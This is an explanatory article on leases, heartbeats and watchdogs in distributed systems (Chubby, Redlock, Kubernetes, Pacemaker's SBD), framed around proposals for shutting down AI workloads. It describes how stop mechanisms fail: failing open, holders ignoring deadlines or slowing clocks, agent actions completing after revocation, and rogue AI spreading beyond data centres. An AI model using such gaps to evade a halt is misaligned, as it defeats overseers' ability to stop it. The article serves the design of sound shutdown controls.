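# Computing that runs only while its permission is renewed: leases, expiring licences and the shutdown of AI workloads

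## Leases, and how expiry differs from an order to stop

In computing, a lease is permission to hold or do something for a fixed time, and it lapses unless an authority renews it. The authority can be a software service, a company or a public body. The holder can be a program, a machine, a chip or an AI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, using other software). The term of a lease runs from its grant or latest renewal to its expiry. Engineers have used leases since the late 1980s so that one crashed computer does not hold up all the others. Researchers have since proposed leases for AI, for instance for chips that stop working unless their licence is renewed.

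The proposals respond to the difficulty of shutting down AI systems quickly. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says governments may need to shut down a data centre quickly because a rogue AI is running there, or because an attacker is using an AI for a large cyberattack. But strong AI systems run across many computers, so unplugging one machine would not stop them, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

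### How redundancy keeps work running

Cloud companies design their systems so that customers' work survives the loss of a part. Amazon's *Static stability using Availability Zones* describes how its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, does this. Amazon divides each region into zones that stand some distance apart and share no power supply. A service that runs in three zones keeps 50% more capacity than it needs, so if one zone fails, a load balancer (the component that hands out incoming requests) can send the traffic to the other two without anyone having to start a new machine. A database usually has one primary copy that takes all the changes and a standby copy in another zone. If the primary fails, the standby takes over, which engineers call failover.

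AWS also separates the control plane, the systems that start, configure and track computing work, from the machines that do the work. A fault in the control plane may prevent customers from launching new machines, but machines already running continue because each physical server keeps its own copy of the information it needs to route traffic. AWS says it protects running machines in this way mainly because most customers care more about them than about launching new ones, and because the control plane has more components and is therefore more likely to fail.

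The same features can undo a local shutdown. Amazon's Auto Scaling service keeps a group of machines at a number the customer has chosen. According to AWS's *Health checks for instances in an Auto Scaling group*, the service treats a machine as healthy until it receives notice otherwise, and it replaces any machine that ends unexpectedly, including one that a user has shut down by hand. To end the work for good, an operator has to change the group's settings, which requires a working control plane.

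Closing a whole data centre may not be enough either. *Why an AI 'Kill Switch' Is Harder Than It Sounds*, published by A-Team Insight, which covers financial technology, lists what can happen next: traffic moves to another region, backup systems start up, and queued tasks continue. The article accepts that a shutdown could work on a system that runs in one place, such as a training run, but it could also cut off unrelated customers who share the building. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* points out that an AI that had spread to personal computers would be much harder to stop than one in a data centre.

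### The lease of 1989

The lease began as a way to stop computers using out-of-date copies of files. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) came out of work at Stanford University on networks in which many workstations read files from one shared server. To save time, each workstation kept local copies of the files it had read, in a cache. If someone else then changed a file on the server, the workstation could go on using the old version. Some systems of the time checked with the server at every read, which was slow. Others relied on a broadcast message reaching every machine, which failed when messages got lost.

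Gray and Cheriton's server instead attaches a lease to each file it sends out. During the lease's term, the server must get the holder's approval before it lets anyone change the file. In their example, a workstation runs the typesetting program latex and gets a 10-second lease on the program file. If the user runs latex again 5 seconds later, the workstation immediately uses its local copy. If the user runs it after the lease has expired, the workstation must first check with the server, which renews the lease and, if the file has changed, sends the new version.

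Suppose an administrator wants to install a new version of latex. The server asks every holder for approval, and each holder that agrees discards its copy. If a workstation has crashed and cannot answer, the server waits until that workstation's lease runs out, at most 10 seconds, and then installs the new version, so a crashed holder cannot block the others for ever. The server grants no new leases on the file in the meantime, because they could prolong the wait. If the server itself crashes, it must still honour its earlier leases when it restarts. It can do this without a full record of them, by storing the longest term it had granted and delaying all changes for that long after restarting.

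The scheme depends on both sides agreeing, at least roughly, on when the term ends. The holder receives the lease slightly after the server sends it, and the two clocks may differ. Gray and Cheriton therefore give the holder a shorter effective term, $t_c$, than the server's term, $t_s$:

$$t_c = \max\bigl(0,\; t_s - (m_{prop} + 2m_{proc}) - \varepsilon\bigr)$$

Here $m_{prop}$ is the time a message takes to travel, $m_{proc}$ is the time each end takes to process it (hence the factor of 2), and $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for clock error. Suppose the term is 10 seconds, the travel time 0.05 seconds, the processing time 0.005 seconds and the clock allowance 0.1 seconds. The message arrives after 0.06 seconds, so the effective term is 10 − 0.06 − 0.1 = 9.84 seconds. The holder stops using the lease 9.90 seconds after the server sent it, a tenth of a second before the server treats it as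 expired. If the term were only 0.15 seconds, the same delays and clock allowance would reduce the effective term to zero. Readers would then gain nothing from the lease, but anyone changing the file would still have to wait, so it would be better to have no lease.

The guarantee can fail if the server's clock runs fast, because the server may then allow a change while a holder is still using its lease. It can also fail if a holder's clock runs slow, because the holder may keep using its lease after it has expired by the server's clock. In the example above, a holder's clock running 1% slow would use up almost the whole margin. The opposite clock faults only cause extra messages, because the holder gives up its lease too early.

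A longer lease term saves renewal messages but lengthens the wait after a crash. Gray and Cheriton built a mathematical model of this trade-off and fed it measurements from V, an experimental distributed system. If a workstation reads files at a rate of $R$ per second and its lease lasts $t_c$ seconds, one request to the server covers about $1 + Rt_c$ reads. They measured 0.864 reads per second, so a lease of about 10 seconds covered nearly ten reads. The traffic needed to keep copies consistent fell to 10% of what it was when the workstation checked with the server at every read. Because those checks had made up 30% of the server's traffic, total traffic fell by 27%. It was then only 4.5% higher than it would have been with leases that never expired, so longer terms could reduce it little further.

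The evidence for the 10-second term is narrow, because the measurements came from one workstation recompiling one program, and the figures for files shared among several users came only from the model. The best term also varies with the setting. On a network with a round trip of 100 milliseconds, modelled response times were 10.1% longer with a 10-second lease than with an unlimited one, and 3.6% longer with a 30-second lease. A lease on AI work would need its own calculation, since the overhead of a renewal and the harm from a delay would both be different.

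These leases kept data consistent, and Gray and Cheriton did not mean them to halt computation. When a lease expired, the workstation kept running but could no longer use its local copy without checking that it was current. Later systems, including Google's Chubby lock service, used leases for other purposes, but a lease meant to stop work always needs a separate mechanism to end the work when the lease expires.

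### Stopping by order and stopping by silence

An order to stop works only if it arrives and the recipient obeys it. The later version of the Andrew file system, a 1980s system that Gray and Cheriton compare with their own design, shows this weakness. It gave workstations permission with no time limit and relied on the server to notify them when a file changed. If a notice didn't get through, the server allowed the change anyway, and the workstation could keep using the old file until it next contacted the server. Regular checks limited that period to ten minutes. Under a lease, the permission expires on schedule even if a message is lost.

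Gray and Cheriton also describe a way to withdraw permission without contacting individual leaseholders. For standard system files, which almost every workstation uses, the server sends out a regular message that renews everyone's leases at once. When an administrator wants to change one of these files, the server leaves it out of the next message and waits for the old leases to run out. The server doesn't need a list of leaseholders or replies from them. The AI proposals are similar in that the authority would stop work by declining to renew permission.

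A stop mechanism does nothing if the signal to stop is never sent, as Perez (2026) observes in *The Law of Stop*, a study of legal powers to halt machines and companies. In 2014, several alarms went off during a toxic gas release at a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, but the control room staff misread them, and four workers died.

An order to stop can also be received and acknowledged and still leave work running. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that has placed a message in a remote queue and made a reservation with an outside service. Even after the operator cancels the task, revokes the agent's access token and sees the local program exit, a remote worker can still pick up the message and complete the reservation. In their tests, two runs that only cancelled the task let an action of this kind through.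 Two other runs, which retired the agent's permission and had the receiving service refuse it, blocked the action.

Zhu and Wang note that short-lived credentials, or credentials that need a regular heartbeat (a message sent at fixed intervals to renew them), limit how long an agent keeps its authority after its controller is lost. But a job that checks its permission only once, at the start, can keep running after that permission expires.

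Treating silence as a reason to stop is older than computing. Perez cites the 1898 rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway, which required a driver to stop the train after running over a detonator, a small explosive charge that crews clipped to the rail as a warning. If no further signal followed, the driver had to treat that as a danger signal. OpenAI now has a partly similar rule, Axios reports. When its monitoring system raises an alert about an agent, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The rule favours stopping when staff are unsure, but it works only if the monitor detects the problem and someone carries out the pause.

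### Failing closed and failing open

When a system cannot complete a check, it fails closed if it stops or refuses a request, and fails open if it continues or allows the request. A lease can halt work only if the system around it fails closed. If a machine keeps running when it cannot reach the authority, cutting the connection is enough to escape the lease.

Security specialists generally regard failing open as a fault. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, traces it to designers who want to save on administration and support by keeping a product working when something goes wrong. One of its examples is a network switch, which normally sends each message only to its intended recipient. If the switch's address table overflows, which an attacker can cause, it may send every message to every machine, including the attacker's.

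Reliability engineers often have good reason to want machines that keep running without renewed permission. Amazon designs its running machines to carry on without the control plane, and most customers would be unhappy with anything else. An abrupt stop is also not always safe. In many process plants, a loss of power or signal automatically drives the equipment to a safe state, but engineers have to work out that state and the steps towards it in advance. Perez explains that cutting the power to a reactor in the wrong order can cause a toxic release. Halting a computation rarely has such violent effects, but hospitals or payment systems may depend on that computation.

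### Three questions about any lease

Two systems can both use leases and yet behave quite differently when a lease runs out. Three questions bring out the difference:

1. Does the lease gate starting work, changing it, or continuing it?
2. Who enforces expiry?
3. What happens when the authority is silent by accident?

A lease on starting work cannot stop work that has already started. A company that loses permission to launch new cloud machines may keep its existing ones running for months. Only a lease on continuing work applies to those machines.

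The 1989 design relied on the holder's own software to stop using an expired copy, which was reasonable for workstations in one organisation. Gray and Cheriton allowed for crashes and lost contact, but not for certain Byzantine failures, in which a machine behaves arbitrarily or deceptively. A holder could keep using its copy past the expiry by ignoring the deadline or slowing its clock. Perez concludes that stopping an AI agent must rely on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or get around.

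A lease that expires because the authority went silent by accident causes a false stop, a halt that nobody intended. A shorter term makes false stops more likely, but it also reduces stop latency, the time from a decision to refuse renewal until the work halts. Suppose a lease lasts 60 minutes and the holder renews it every 20. When the authority decides to refuse renewal, the holder has between 40 and 60 minutes left. The same is true if the authority crashes, because the holder receives no renewal in either case. An outage of half an hour therefore stops nobody, and one of more than an hour stops every holder. Cutting the term to 10 minutes would bring a deliberate stop within 10 minutes, but it would also give the authority's engineers at most 10 minutes to repair a fault before all the work that depended on it halted.

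## Google's Chubby lock service

Chubby is a service inside Google that helps programs running on many machines agree on which of them is in charge. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes its design and early use. The Google File System, for example, stores files across many machines and needs one server to coordinate the others. All the candidates try to take the same exclusive Chubby lock, which only one program can hold at a time. The winner becomes the primary and writes its name in a small file that the rest can read. Before Chubby, a human operator had to step in after a failure in any Google system where two simultaneous primaries would have done damage.

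A primary may hold its lock for hours or days, but the lease that supports the lock lasts only seconds before it must be renewed. Much of Chubby's design helps a program keep its lock through a brief loss of contact, because losing a lock is very disruptive.

Each Chubby installation, or cell, usually has five servers, and three of them must be running for the cell to work. The servers elect a master, which handles all requests. The master has its own lease, a period of a few seconds during which a majority of the servers agree not to elect a different master. They keep extending the lease while the master keeps winning their votes. If the master fails, the other servers wait for its lease to run out and then elect a successor.

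### How a program keeps its session

A program that uses Chubby (a client) opens a session with the master through a software library. The client's locks and its local copies of Chubby files stay valid as long as the session does. The session has a lease, which the client renews with a heartbeat called a KeepAlive.

The master holds each KeepAlive call open until the client's current lease is close to expiring, then replies with a new expiry time. The default extension is 12 seconds. The client sends its next KeepAlive as soon as the reply arrives, so one is nearly always waiting at the master. The master can answer the waiting call early to send urgent news, for instance that someone is changing a file the client has cached. The client must acknowledge the news in its next KeepAlive to renew its session.

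The master can extend a lease but not shorten it. The client runs its own timer and sets it to expire slightly early, as in Gray and Cheriton's design.

If the client's timer runs out before a reply comes, the master may already have ended the session. The library discards the client's local copies, blocks its calls to Chubby and sends the application a "jeopardy" warning so that it can pause its work. A grace period then begins, lasting 45 seconds by default. If a KeepAlive gets through during this period, the library sends a "safe" notice and the application carries on. Otherwise, the library sends an "expired" notice and the blocked calls return with an error.

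Clients renew their leases about every 7 seconds, so a client has between 5 and 12 seconds of its lease left at any moment. If the master stops responding, each client has 50 to 57 seconds, including the grace period, before the library treats the session as expired.

Expiry ends the session and releases the locks but, as with the 1989 leases, does not stop the program. Chubby's locks are also advisory, so a lock on a file prevents other programs from taking the same lock but not from using the file. Burrows and colleagues at Google rejected mandatory locks because enforcing them would have meant rewriting the many other services that the locks protected, and because staff who needed to look at a locked file would have had to shut down the application using it.

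### One failover, step by step

Suppose a client renews its lease at time zero, the master crashes 3 seconds later, and electing a new master takes 30 seconds, the longest time Burrows mentions.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The client receives a 12-second lease and sends its next KeepAlive |
| 3 s | The master crashes with that call unanswered |
| Just before 12 s | The client's timer runs out, the library sends the jeopardy warning and the grace period starts |
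| 33 s | The remaining servers finish electing a new master |
| Soon after 33 s | A KeepAlive succeeds and the library sends the safe notice |
| 57 s | The grace period would have ended here |

The new master first chooses a new epoch number, which clients must include in every call so that the master doesn't act on a message meant for its predecessor. The client's first KeepAlive fails because it has the old number, and the client tries again with the new one. Meanwhile, the new master rebuilds the list of sessions and locks from a database that all the servers copy, and extends every session's lease to the longest that the old master could have granted. It then notifies each client of the failover. Normal work resumes only after every client has acknowledged the notice or its session has expired, so one dead client can delay all the others for the length of a lease.

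In this example, the application waits a little over 20 seconds for Chubby but keeps its lock. Most failovers are less disruptive. Burrows reports two elections that took 4 and 6 seconds, so the client in the example would have reached the new master before its timer ran out.

The timer that officially counts down each session's lease runs on the master. If the master dies, the timer stops, which Burrows points out amounts to extending the lease, so no session can expire at the master's end while there is no master. Only the client's own clock is still running, so a master crash ends a session only if the client's library stops waiting for a new master.

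Burrows admits that the failover code, which runs far less often than the rest of the system, was "a rich source of interesting bugs".

### Holders that act after their lease has lapsed

If the master is healthy but the network between it and a client breaks, the master lets the client's session lapse after at most 12 seconds and can then give the lock to another client. The old holder may still be in its grace period. The library blocks its calls to Chubby during that period, but the holder can go on sending commands to a file server unless its developers wrote it to pause.

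Even a carefully written program can act after its lease has expired. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, describes a program that takes a lock, reads a file and then freezes while its language's garbage collector reclaims unused memory. Such pauses are normally short but have sometimes lasted minutes. If the lease runs out during the pause, a second program can take the lock and change the file. The first program then resumes where it stopped and overwrites those changes. HBase, a widely used database, once had this bug.

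Checking the lease just before writing doesn't help, because the pause can fall between the check and the write. Network delays can cause the same problem without any pause. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub, the code-hosting company, in which messages spent about 90 seconds in transit. With a delay like that, a command sent while a program's lease was valid could arrive long after the lease had expired.

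Chubby's main protection is the sequencer, a short piece of data that a lock holder can request from Chubby and attach to its commands. It contains the lock's name, whether the lock is exclusive or shared, and a generation number that rises each time the lock goes from free to held. A file server should reject a command if its sequencer is out of date. If the server has its own Chubby session, it can find out whether the sequencer is still valid. Otherwise, it can compare the generation number with the most recent one it has seen.

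Many of Google's existing servers did not check sequencers, so Chubby also offered a cruder measure. When a holder fails or loses contact, Chubby stops anyone else from taking its lock for a period called the lock-delay, which the client can set to as much as one minute. There is no delay when a holder releases its lock normally. A full minute is longer than the 45-second grace period, so a holder that has lost contact but is working properly will have received its expired notice before anyone else can take the lock. Burrows calls the measure imperfect, and a holder that freezes for several minutes, or a command stuck in the network, can outlast the delay.

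Kleppmann argues that locks need this kind of protection wherever a mistake would corrupt data. His version is the fencing token, a number that increases each time the lock is granted. Suppose the first program gets token 33 and freezes, and the second gets token 34 and writes to the file. When the first program wakes and sends its write with token 33, the storage server rejects the write because it has already accepted token 34. Kleppmann considers this protection unnecessary when a lock only prevents duplicate work, since an occasional failure would waste a few cents of computing or send an email twice.

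Kleppmann criticised Redlock, a method of making locks with Redis, a popular database for short-lived data. In Redlock, a client asks five Redis servers for the same expiring lock and holds it if a majority agree. Kleppmann objected that Redlock produced no increasing number to use as a token, and that it relied on clocks. If a client had the lock on three servers and the clock on one of them jumped forward, that server would release the lock early. A second client could then get the lock from a majority of servers while the first was still using it.

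Salvatore Sanfilippo, who designed Redlock and writes as antirez (2016), replied the next day. He agreed that Redlock should use a type of clock that cannot jump, but argued that it otherwise needs only machines that count seconds at roughly the same speed. He also said that people most need a strong lock when they have no other control over the thing it protects. A storage server that can reject late writes already has a way to resolve conflicts, so a weaker lock would do. Many resources cannot check a token, for example when the lock governs the movement of physical objects or calls to another company's service. For resources that can, he proposed a random label instead of a rising number. The holder marks the resource with its label before starting, and the write goes through only if the label is still there.

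Kleppmann accepted that some of these points were good but did not change the conclusion. *The Redlock Algorithm*, a later page on antirez's site, says both agree that fencing tokens give stronger guarantees when the resource supports them. The objection about physical objects and outside services is a good one, but, as antirez says, a late holder is a problem for every expiring lock. If nothing at the receiving end can refuse a command, a lease makes a late action unlikely but cannot rule it out.

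Fencing that only compares token numbers also cannot stop a holder that has no successor, which matters more for stopping work than for sharing files. The server will reject token 33 once it has received token 34. But if the authority lets a lease lapse and gives the lock to nobody else, there is no token 34, and the late write succeeds. To block that write, the server has to check whether the lease is still valid, as Chubby's first kind of sequencer check does. Both methods block only the holder's effect on that one server, and the holder goes on computing.

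### How often Chubby failed

Burrows reports that a sample of Chubby cells recorded 61 outages over a few weeks, in a total of 700 cell-days (one cell-day is one cell running for one day). Most outages lasted 15 seconds or less, and 52 lasted under 30 seconds. Network maintenance caused four of the nine longer outages, suspected connection problems caused two, software errors caused two and overload caused one.

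At that rate, a cell would have about 32 outages a year (61 ÷ 700 × 365), of which about 5 would last more than 30 seconds. The second figure is based on only nine events, so the true rate could easily have been half or twice as high. Burrows left out maintenance that shut down the whole data centre and counted a cell as working whenever it had a master ready to serve, an assumption he calls optimistic.

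Outages of under 30 seconds barely affected most of Google's applications, which is consistent with the 50 to 57 seconds a client could wait before losing its session. With a 12-second lease and no grace period, clients could have lost their locks in many of the same outages. Burrows does not say how long the nine longer outages lasted, so it is unknown how many outlasted the grace period.

In a typical Chubby cell, lease renewals, called KeepAlives, made up 93% of all calls, while requests to take a lock made up about 31 calls in a million. A master could serve around 90,000 clients before becoming overloaded, and an overloaded master usually failed by answering KeepAlives too late, which ended sessions. To prevent this, a busy master could lengthen leases from 12 seconds to about 60. Clients then renewed less often, but the longest they would wait for an unresponsive master rose to 105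 seconds. Longer leases would also delay a deliberate stop.

The choice of network protocol also caused false stops. Google's engineers at first sent KeepAlives over TCP, the internet's standard protocol for reliable delivery. TCP slows down when a network is congested, regardless of lease deadlines, so many clients lost their sessions at busy times. The engineers had to switch to UDP, a simpler protocol that doesn't slow down.

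### Programs that could not cope without it

Brief outages did the most harm where developers had assumed that Chubby would always be available. After a failover, Chubby notifies each client that it may have missed events and should check for changes. Many developers instead wrote their applications to crash when the notice arrived, so the applications went down even though the lock had survived and the master was running again.

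In a worse case, hundreds of machines in one Google system all began a recovery procedure whenever Chubby elected a new master. The election took seconds, but the recovery took tens of minutes. Burrows estimates that this multiplied the effect of one failure by a hundred, both in time and in the number of machines. For work that is slow to restart, the length of an outage at the authority can therefore be a poor measure of the disruption a false stop causes.

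Google's engineers responded by reviewing how teams planned to use Chubby and supplying libraries that shielded programs from its outages. They also used the review after each outage to make applications less sensitive to later ones.

Developers were most overconfident about the global cell, whose five servers are in widely separated parts of the world. It almost never went down, because several distant data centres would have to fail at once. But a program far from those servers could lose its connection to them while they were still working. Burrows notes that a program usually found its local cell more dependable than the global one, partly because maintenance that took down the local cell often took down the program as well. AI chips that relied on a distant public authority to renew their permission could likewise lose contact with it while it was still working.

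*Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering (the work of keeping large services running), reports that global Chubby did much better than its service level objective. This is a target for how well a service should perform, such as the share of time it is available. Teams began to build services that could not work without Chubby, and when it failed, the public noticed some of the resulting outages.

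Google's engineers deliberately take the global Chubby service down in any quarter when real failures have not used up the downtime that its target allows. A target of 99.99%, for example, would allow about 13 minutes a quarter. The planned outage exposes services that depend too heavily on Chubby while the dependence is new and easier to remove.

*SLOs, SLIs, SLAs, oh my* (Ross and Rensin, 2017) describes a similar exercise with a group of Google test servers that some teams had begun to use for important services. Each quarter, the servers' owners send a warning and then block all but a few approved users for several hours. They can reverse the block quickly if it causes a major problem, and afterwards they help the affected teams move elsewhere. The same method could test a lease on AI work, because nobody can find out what a missed renewal would do if the authority that grants renewals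 never fails. But the test does interrupt service, and Google can tolerate it partly because it owns both the lock service and the programs that depend on it.

Deliberate outages did not prevent every accident. Google Cloud (2019) reported that on 22 October 2019 a Chubby failure disrupted the control plane for its cloud network in one zone of the western United States. Programs there gained and lost leadership in quick succession, which stopped them from setting up network connections for new machines. A bug in the code that handled changes of leader also sent out invalid settings, and about 20% of the running machines in the zone lost all network traffic for 2 hours and 31 minutes, although their existing routes were meant to stay in place. Repeated changes of leader strain such code more than a single long outage would, and a grace period offers less protection against them.

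### Present practice

Chubby's role has grown well beyond choosing leaders. Virji and Suriar (2023) write in *Looking at SRE Needs and Trends over Two Decades* that programs at Google came to use it to find one another and receive their configuration files, among other essential tasks. According to *Google Cloud CRITICAL*, an archived Google incident report, the company's data centres check permissions against lists kept in "a highly available lock service". The report does not name Chubby, though Burrows listed access control lists among the files Chubby stored. The detailed figures for lease terms and outages date from 2006, and Google may have changed its settings since.

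Other companies' systems have adopted Chubby's approach. *PaxosLease Revisited* (2026) credits Chubby with making it standard to combine leases with Paxos, the voting method that lets a group of servers agree even when some of them fail. Fencing has also reached commercial software. Hazelcast's *Distributed Locks are Dead; Long Live Distributed Locks!* introduces FencedLock, a product named after Kleppmann's term.

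Database designers are still trying to shorten the wait that a lease imposes after a failure. *LeaseGuard* (2025) gives the example of TiKV, a database in which the leader of the lease-management service itself holds a 10-second lease. When that leader fails, the service is unavailable for 10 seconds. *LeaseGuard* proposes a design that lets servers elect a new leader before the old lease expires.

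## Kubernetes heartbeats and hardware watchdogs

A network fault can cut a machine off from the systems that manage it while its programs are still working normally. From outside, this looks much like a crash, because the heartbeats stop in both cases. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, lets the programs on the isolated machine keep running and may start replacements elsewhere. Pacemaker, open-source software that keeps databases and similar services running on a group of machines, can have the isolated machine reset itself before the others take over its work.

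### How Kubernetes notices a silent machine

Kubernetes runs containers, which are programs packaged with the files they need. It groups containers into pods and places each pod on a machine, called a node. On every node, a program called the kubelet starts and stops pods as the control plane instructs.

Each node has a Lease object, a small record that the control plane stores. According to Kubernetes' *Node Status*, the kubelet updates this record every 10 seconds. If an update fails, the kubelet retries after 200 milliseconds, then at growing intervals of up to 7 seconds. Kubernetes' *Leases* explains that the control plane uses the time of the latest renewal, which the record holds, to judge whether the node is available. Kubernetes' developers introduced these records so that heartbeats would use fewer resources. *KEP-589*, the design proposal, aimed to shrink the cluster's central database,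 which had to store much larger status reports.

A node's Lease object serves as a heartbeat and does not give the node permission to run anything. If renewal fails, the kubelet keeps trying and leaves the pods running. Only the control plane acts on the lapse, through its node controller, which checks every node at 5-second intervals. By default, the controller marks a node's condition as "Unknown" after 50 seconds without a heartbeat, according to Kubernetes' *kube-controller-manager*. It also adds an "unreachable" taint, a marker that keeps new pods off the node and leads to the eviction of those already there. Kubernetes' *Taints and Tolerations* gives the default wait before eviction as 300 seconds.

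The table shows what happens with the default settings of version 1.36, from 2026, if the network fails just after a renewal.

| Time | Control plane | Isolated machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Records a renewal | Loses its connection |
| 10 s | Receives no renewal | The kubelet starts retrying and the pods keep running |
| 50–55 s | Marks the node "Unknown" and places no new pods there | The pods keep running |
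| 350–355 s | Marks the pods for deletion, so that replacements can start on other nodes | The pods keep running |
| When the network returns | Passes on the deletion | The kubelet stops the pods |

If the network fails just before a renewal is due, the control plane reacts up to 10 seconds sooner. If the connection returns within the 300 seconds, the control plane removes the taint and the pods stay on the node.

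The control plane cannot deliver the deletion while the node is out of reach, and the pods may keep running until it can, according to the Kubernetes documentation. AWS's *Configure pod eviction time* confirms that the control plane schedules new pods once the wait is over. After about six minutes, two copies of the same program may therefore be running, and both may continue for as long as the fault lasts. The lapse alerts the control plane to a fault but does not limit how long the isolated copy can run.

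### Avoiding two copies of the same program

Two copies of a database server with the same identity can destroy data, though two copies of a simple web server may do no harm. For programs like databases, Kubernetes has the StatefulSet, a group of pods with fixed identities. It is meant to run at most one pod with each identity at a time.

Kubernetes' *Force Delete StatefulSet Pods* describes what happens when a StatefulSet pod is on an unreachable node. The control plane marks the pod for deletion but does not start a replacement while the old pod's record exists. The record is removed if the kubelet reconnects and stops the pod, or if an operator or the node controller deletes the node's record. An operator can also force the pod's deletion, which frees its identity immediately without confirmation that the pod has stopped. The operator thereby vouches that the old pod will never contact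 the rest of the group again. If the operator is wrong, the old pod and its replacement may both act at the same time.

With a StatefulSet, the interruption lasts longer because Kubernetes waits to avoid running a duplicate pod. This protects the data but does not stop the isolated pod.

### When many machines fall silent

Whoever deploys a pod can change how long it stays on an unreachable node. In an example from the Kubernetes documentation, the owner of an application with a lot of local data might set the wait to 6,000 seconds (100 minutes) in the hope that the network recovers first. Owners can also remove the limit. Pods in a DaemonSet, which typically provide supporting services on each node, have no limit by default, so the control plane never evicts them for this reason. An administrator can turn off this kind of eviction for the whole cluster.

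Kubernetes also evicts pods more slowly when many machines stop sending heartbeats, since the cause is then more likely to be the network than the machines. According to Kubernetes' *Nodes*, the node controller normally evicts pods from at most one node every 10 seconds. If at least 55% of the nodes in a zone are unhealthy, it slows to one node every 100 seconds, or stops evicting if the zone has 50 nodes or fewer. In a zone of 1,000 nodes with 600 unhealthy, evicting pods from all 600 would take almost 17 hours, compared with 100 minutes at the normal rate.

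If every node in one zone stops sending heartbeats while other zones are healthy, the controller returns to its normal eviction rate so that the work can move to the healthy zones. But if every node in every zone stops sending them, the controller treats the problem as a broken connection to the control plane and evicts nothing.

These rules protect Kubernetes from false stops, but they also prevent an authority from halting a cluster's work by cutting all the nodes off from the control plane. The existing pods would keep running, and the control plane would not mark them for deletion.

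### Leader election in the control plane

Kubernetes also uses leases to choose a leader among copies of some of its own components. An operator may run several copies of the controller manager, the program that contains the node controller, but only one should be active at a time. The copies compete for a lease, much as programs do with Chubby, and the one that gets it becomes the leader.

By default, this lease lasts 15 seconds, and the leader tries to renew it every 2 seconds. If renewal fails, the leader keeps trying for 10 seconds and then stops leading. A standby copy waits until it has seen no renewal for 15 seconds before trying to take over. A working leader should therefore stop leading a few seconds before a successor starts.

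As with Redlock, the copies' clocks need only run at roughly the same speed. Kubernetes' *leaderelection* (2024), the documentation for the software library that runs the election, gives the approximate tolerance for differences in clock speed as the ratio of the lease to the renewal deadline. With the defaults, one clock can run about one and a half times as fast as another (15 ÷ 10). A lease of 60 seconds with a deadline of 30 would tolerate a clock running twice as fast, but a failed leader would take longer to replace.

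When the leading program loses the lease, the library notifies it, and it has to stop acting as leader, usually by exiting. As a backup, developers can add a health check that fails if the program has neither renewed its lease nor exited. The kubelet then shuts the program down, which it can do without a connection to the rest of the cluster because it runs on the same machine.

The documentation nevertheless says that the library does not guarantee a single active leader. A leader that freezes for longer than 15 seconds may briefly resume work after another has taken over, like the frozen lock holder in Kleppmann's example. The pods that the controller manager manages keep running whether or not it has a leader.

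### Resetting an isolated machine

Pacemaker's designers put more weight on preventing two copies from running at once. Its clusters often include several machines that can write to the same storage. If the network splits, each side may treat the other as failed and start the same database, a situation called split brain. The two copies may then corrupt the data.

The usual protection is fencing. ClusterLabs' *Fencing*, part of the Pacemaker project's manual, defines this as making a node unable to run services even when it does not respond to commands. The most common method is to cut the node's power. Another is to cut its access to the network or to a shared disk. Cutting the power ends the computation itself, which a fencing token does not do.

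A cluster needs a working connection to the power switch to cut another machine's power. A program called SBD avoids this requirement by having the machine reset itself. (SBD is short for STONITH Block Device or Storage-Based Death, and STONITH stands for "shoot the other node in the head".) SBD relies on a watchdog, a hardware timer that restarts the machine unless software keeps refreshing it. Many server motherboards have one built in.

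SUSE's *Storage protection and SBD*, a guide from a company that sells Linux software, describes a version that uses a small area of shared storage. Each node has a slot there in which other nodes can leave it messages, and SBD on each node keeps reading its own slot. Suppose a cluster has three nodes, A, B and C, and A loses its network connection. With a watchdog timeout of 15 seconds, as in SUSE's example, the sequence is as follows:

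1. B and C can still reach each other, so they form a majority, or quorum. They write a reset message in A's slot.
2. If A can still read the storage, SBD finds the message and restarts the machine.
3. If A cannot read the storage, SBD stops refreshing the watchdog, which restarts the machine within 15 seconds.
4. B and C wait 30 seconds after writing the message, then treat A as stopped and can start its services themselves.

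The reset message is an order, and if it does not reach A, the watchdog resets A instead. The survivors need no reply from A, but they must wait long enough for the watchdog to have acted, so SUSE advises making their wait at least twice the watchdog timeout.

SBD can also work without shared storage. In this diskless mode, it resets a node that loses quorum, according to the program's Debian manual, *sbd*. The default watchdog timeout is 5 seconds, so by SUSE's formula the surviving nodes should wait at least 10 seconds. Both periods start only after the cluster software detects the break. The isolated machine can still stop within seconds, while a pod on an isolated Kubernetes node has no deadline for stopping.

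Recovery on the other nodes is not always automatic. In diskless mode, the survivors' waiting time is zero by default. According to Debian, this means the cluster never treats a lost node as having reset itself. ClusterLabs' *Using SBD With Pacemaker* says the services then stay down until the node rejoins or an administrator confirms that it has stopped. It also warns administrators not to set a waiting time until SBD is running on every node. Otherwise, the survivors could start a service that an unprotected node was still running.

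### Needless resets

A watchdog detects only whether SBD is refreshing it, not whether the programs on the machine are healthy. A fault in SBD or the storage can therefore bring down a machine whose programs were running normally. The manuals describe several ways this can happen, but not how often it does.

Slow storage can cause a node to reset, because SBD has to read a majority of its storage devices within the watchdog timeout. Some servers have several routes to the same storage and need time to notice that one has failed and switch to another. If this takes 20 seconds and the watchdog timeout is 15 seconds, the node can reset even though the storage system was built to tolerate the fault.

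Heavy disk use can delay SBD in the same way. To reduce this risk, SBD runs at a high priority and keeps itself in memory. It also logs a warning if the gap between refreshes exceeds about three-fifths of the timeout, or 3 seconds for a 5-second watchdog. The warning is useful because a machine has no time to record the reason when its watchdog restarts it.

SBD also tolerates some storage failures. With three storage devices, it can lose one without any node resetting. By default, it also checks Pacemaker before acting on the loss of a majority of the devices. If the node is healthy and still belongs to a group with quorum, it keeps running. But the cluster can't tolerate another fault in this state. If an administrator shuts down one node and the number of running nodes falls below quorum, all the remaining nodes reset immediately.

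A two-node cluster has a different problem, because neither side of a split has a majority. Each node may order the other to reset, and both may go down at nearly the same time. SUSE recommends delaying one of the orders so that one node survives, preferably the one running the more important services. Diskless SBD cannot handle this case without a third machine to cast a deciding vote.

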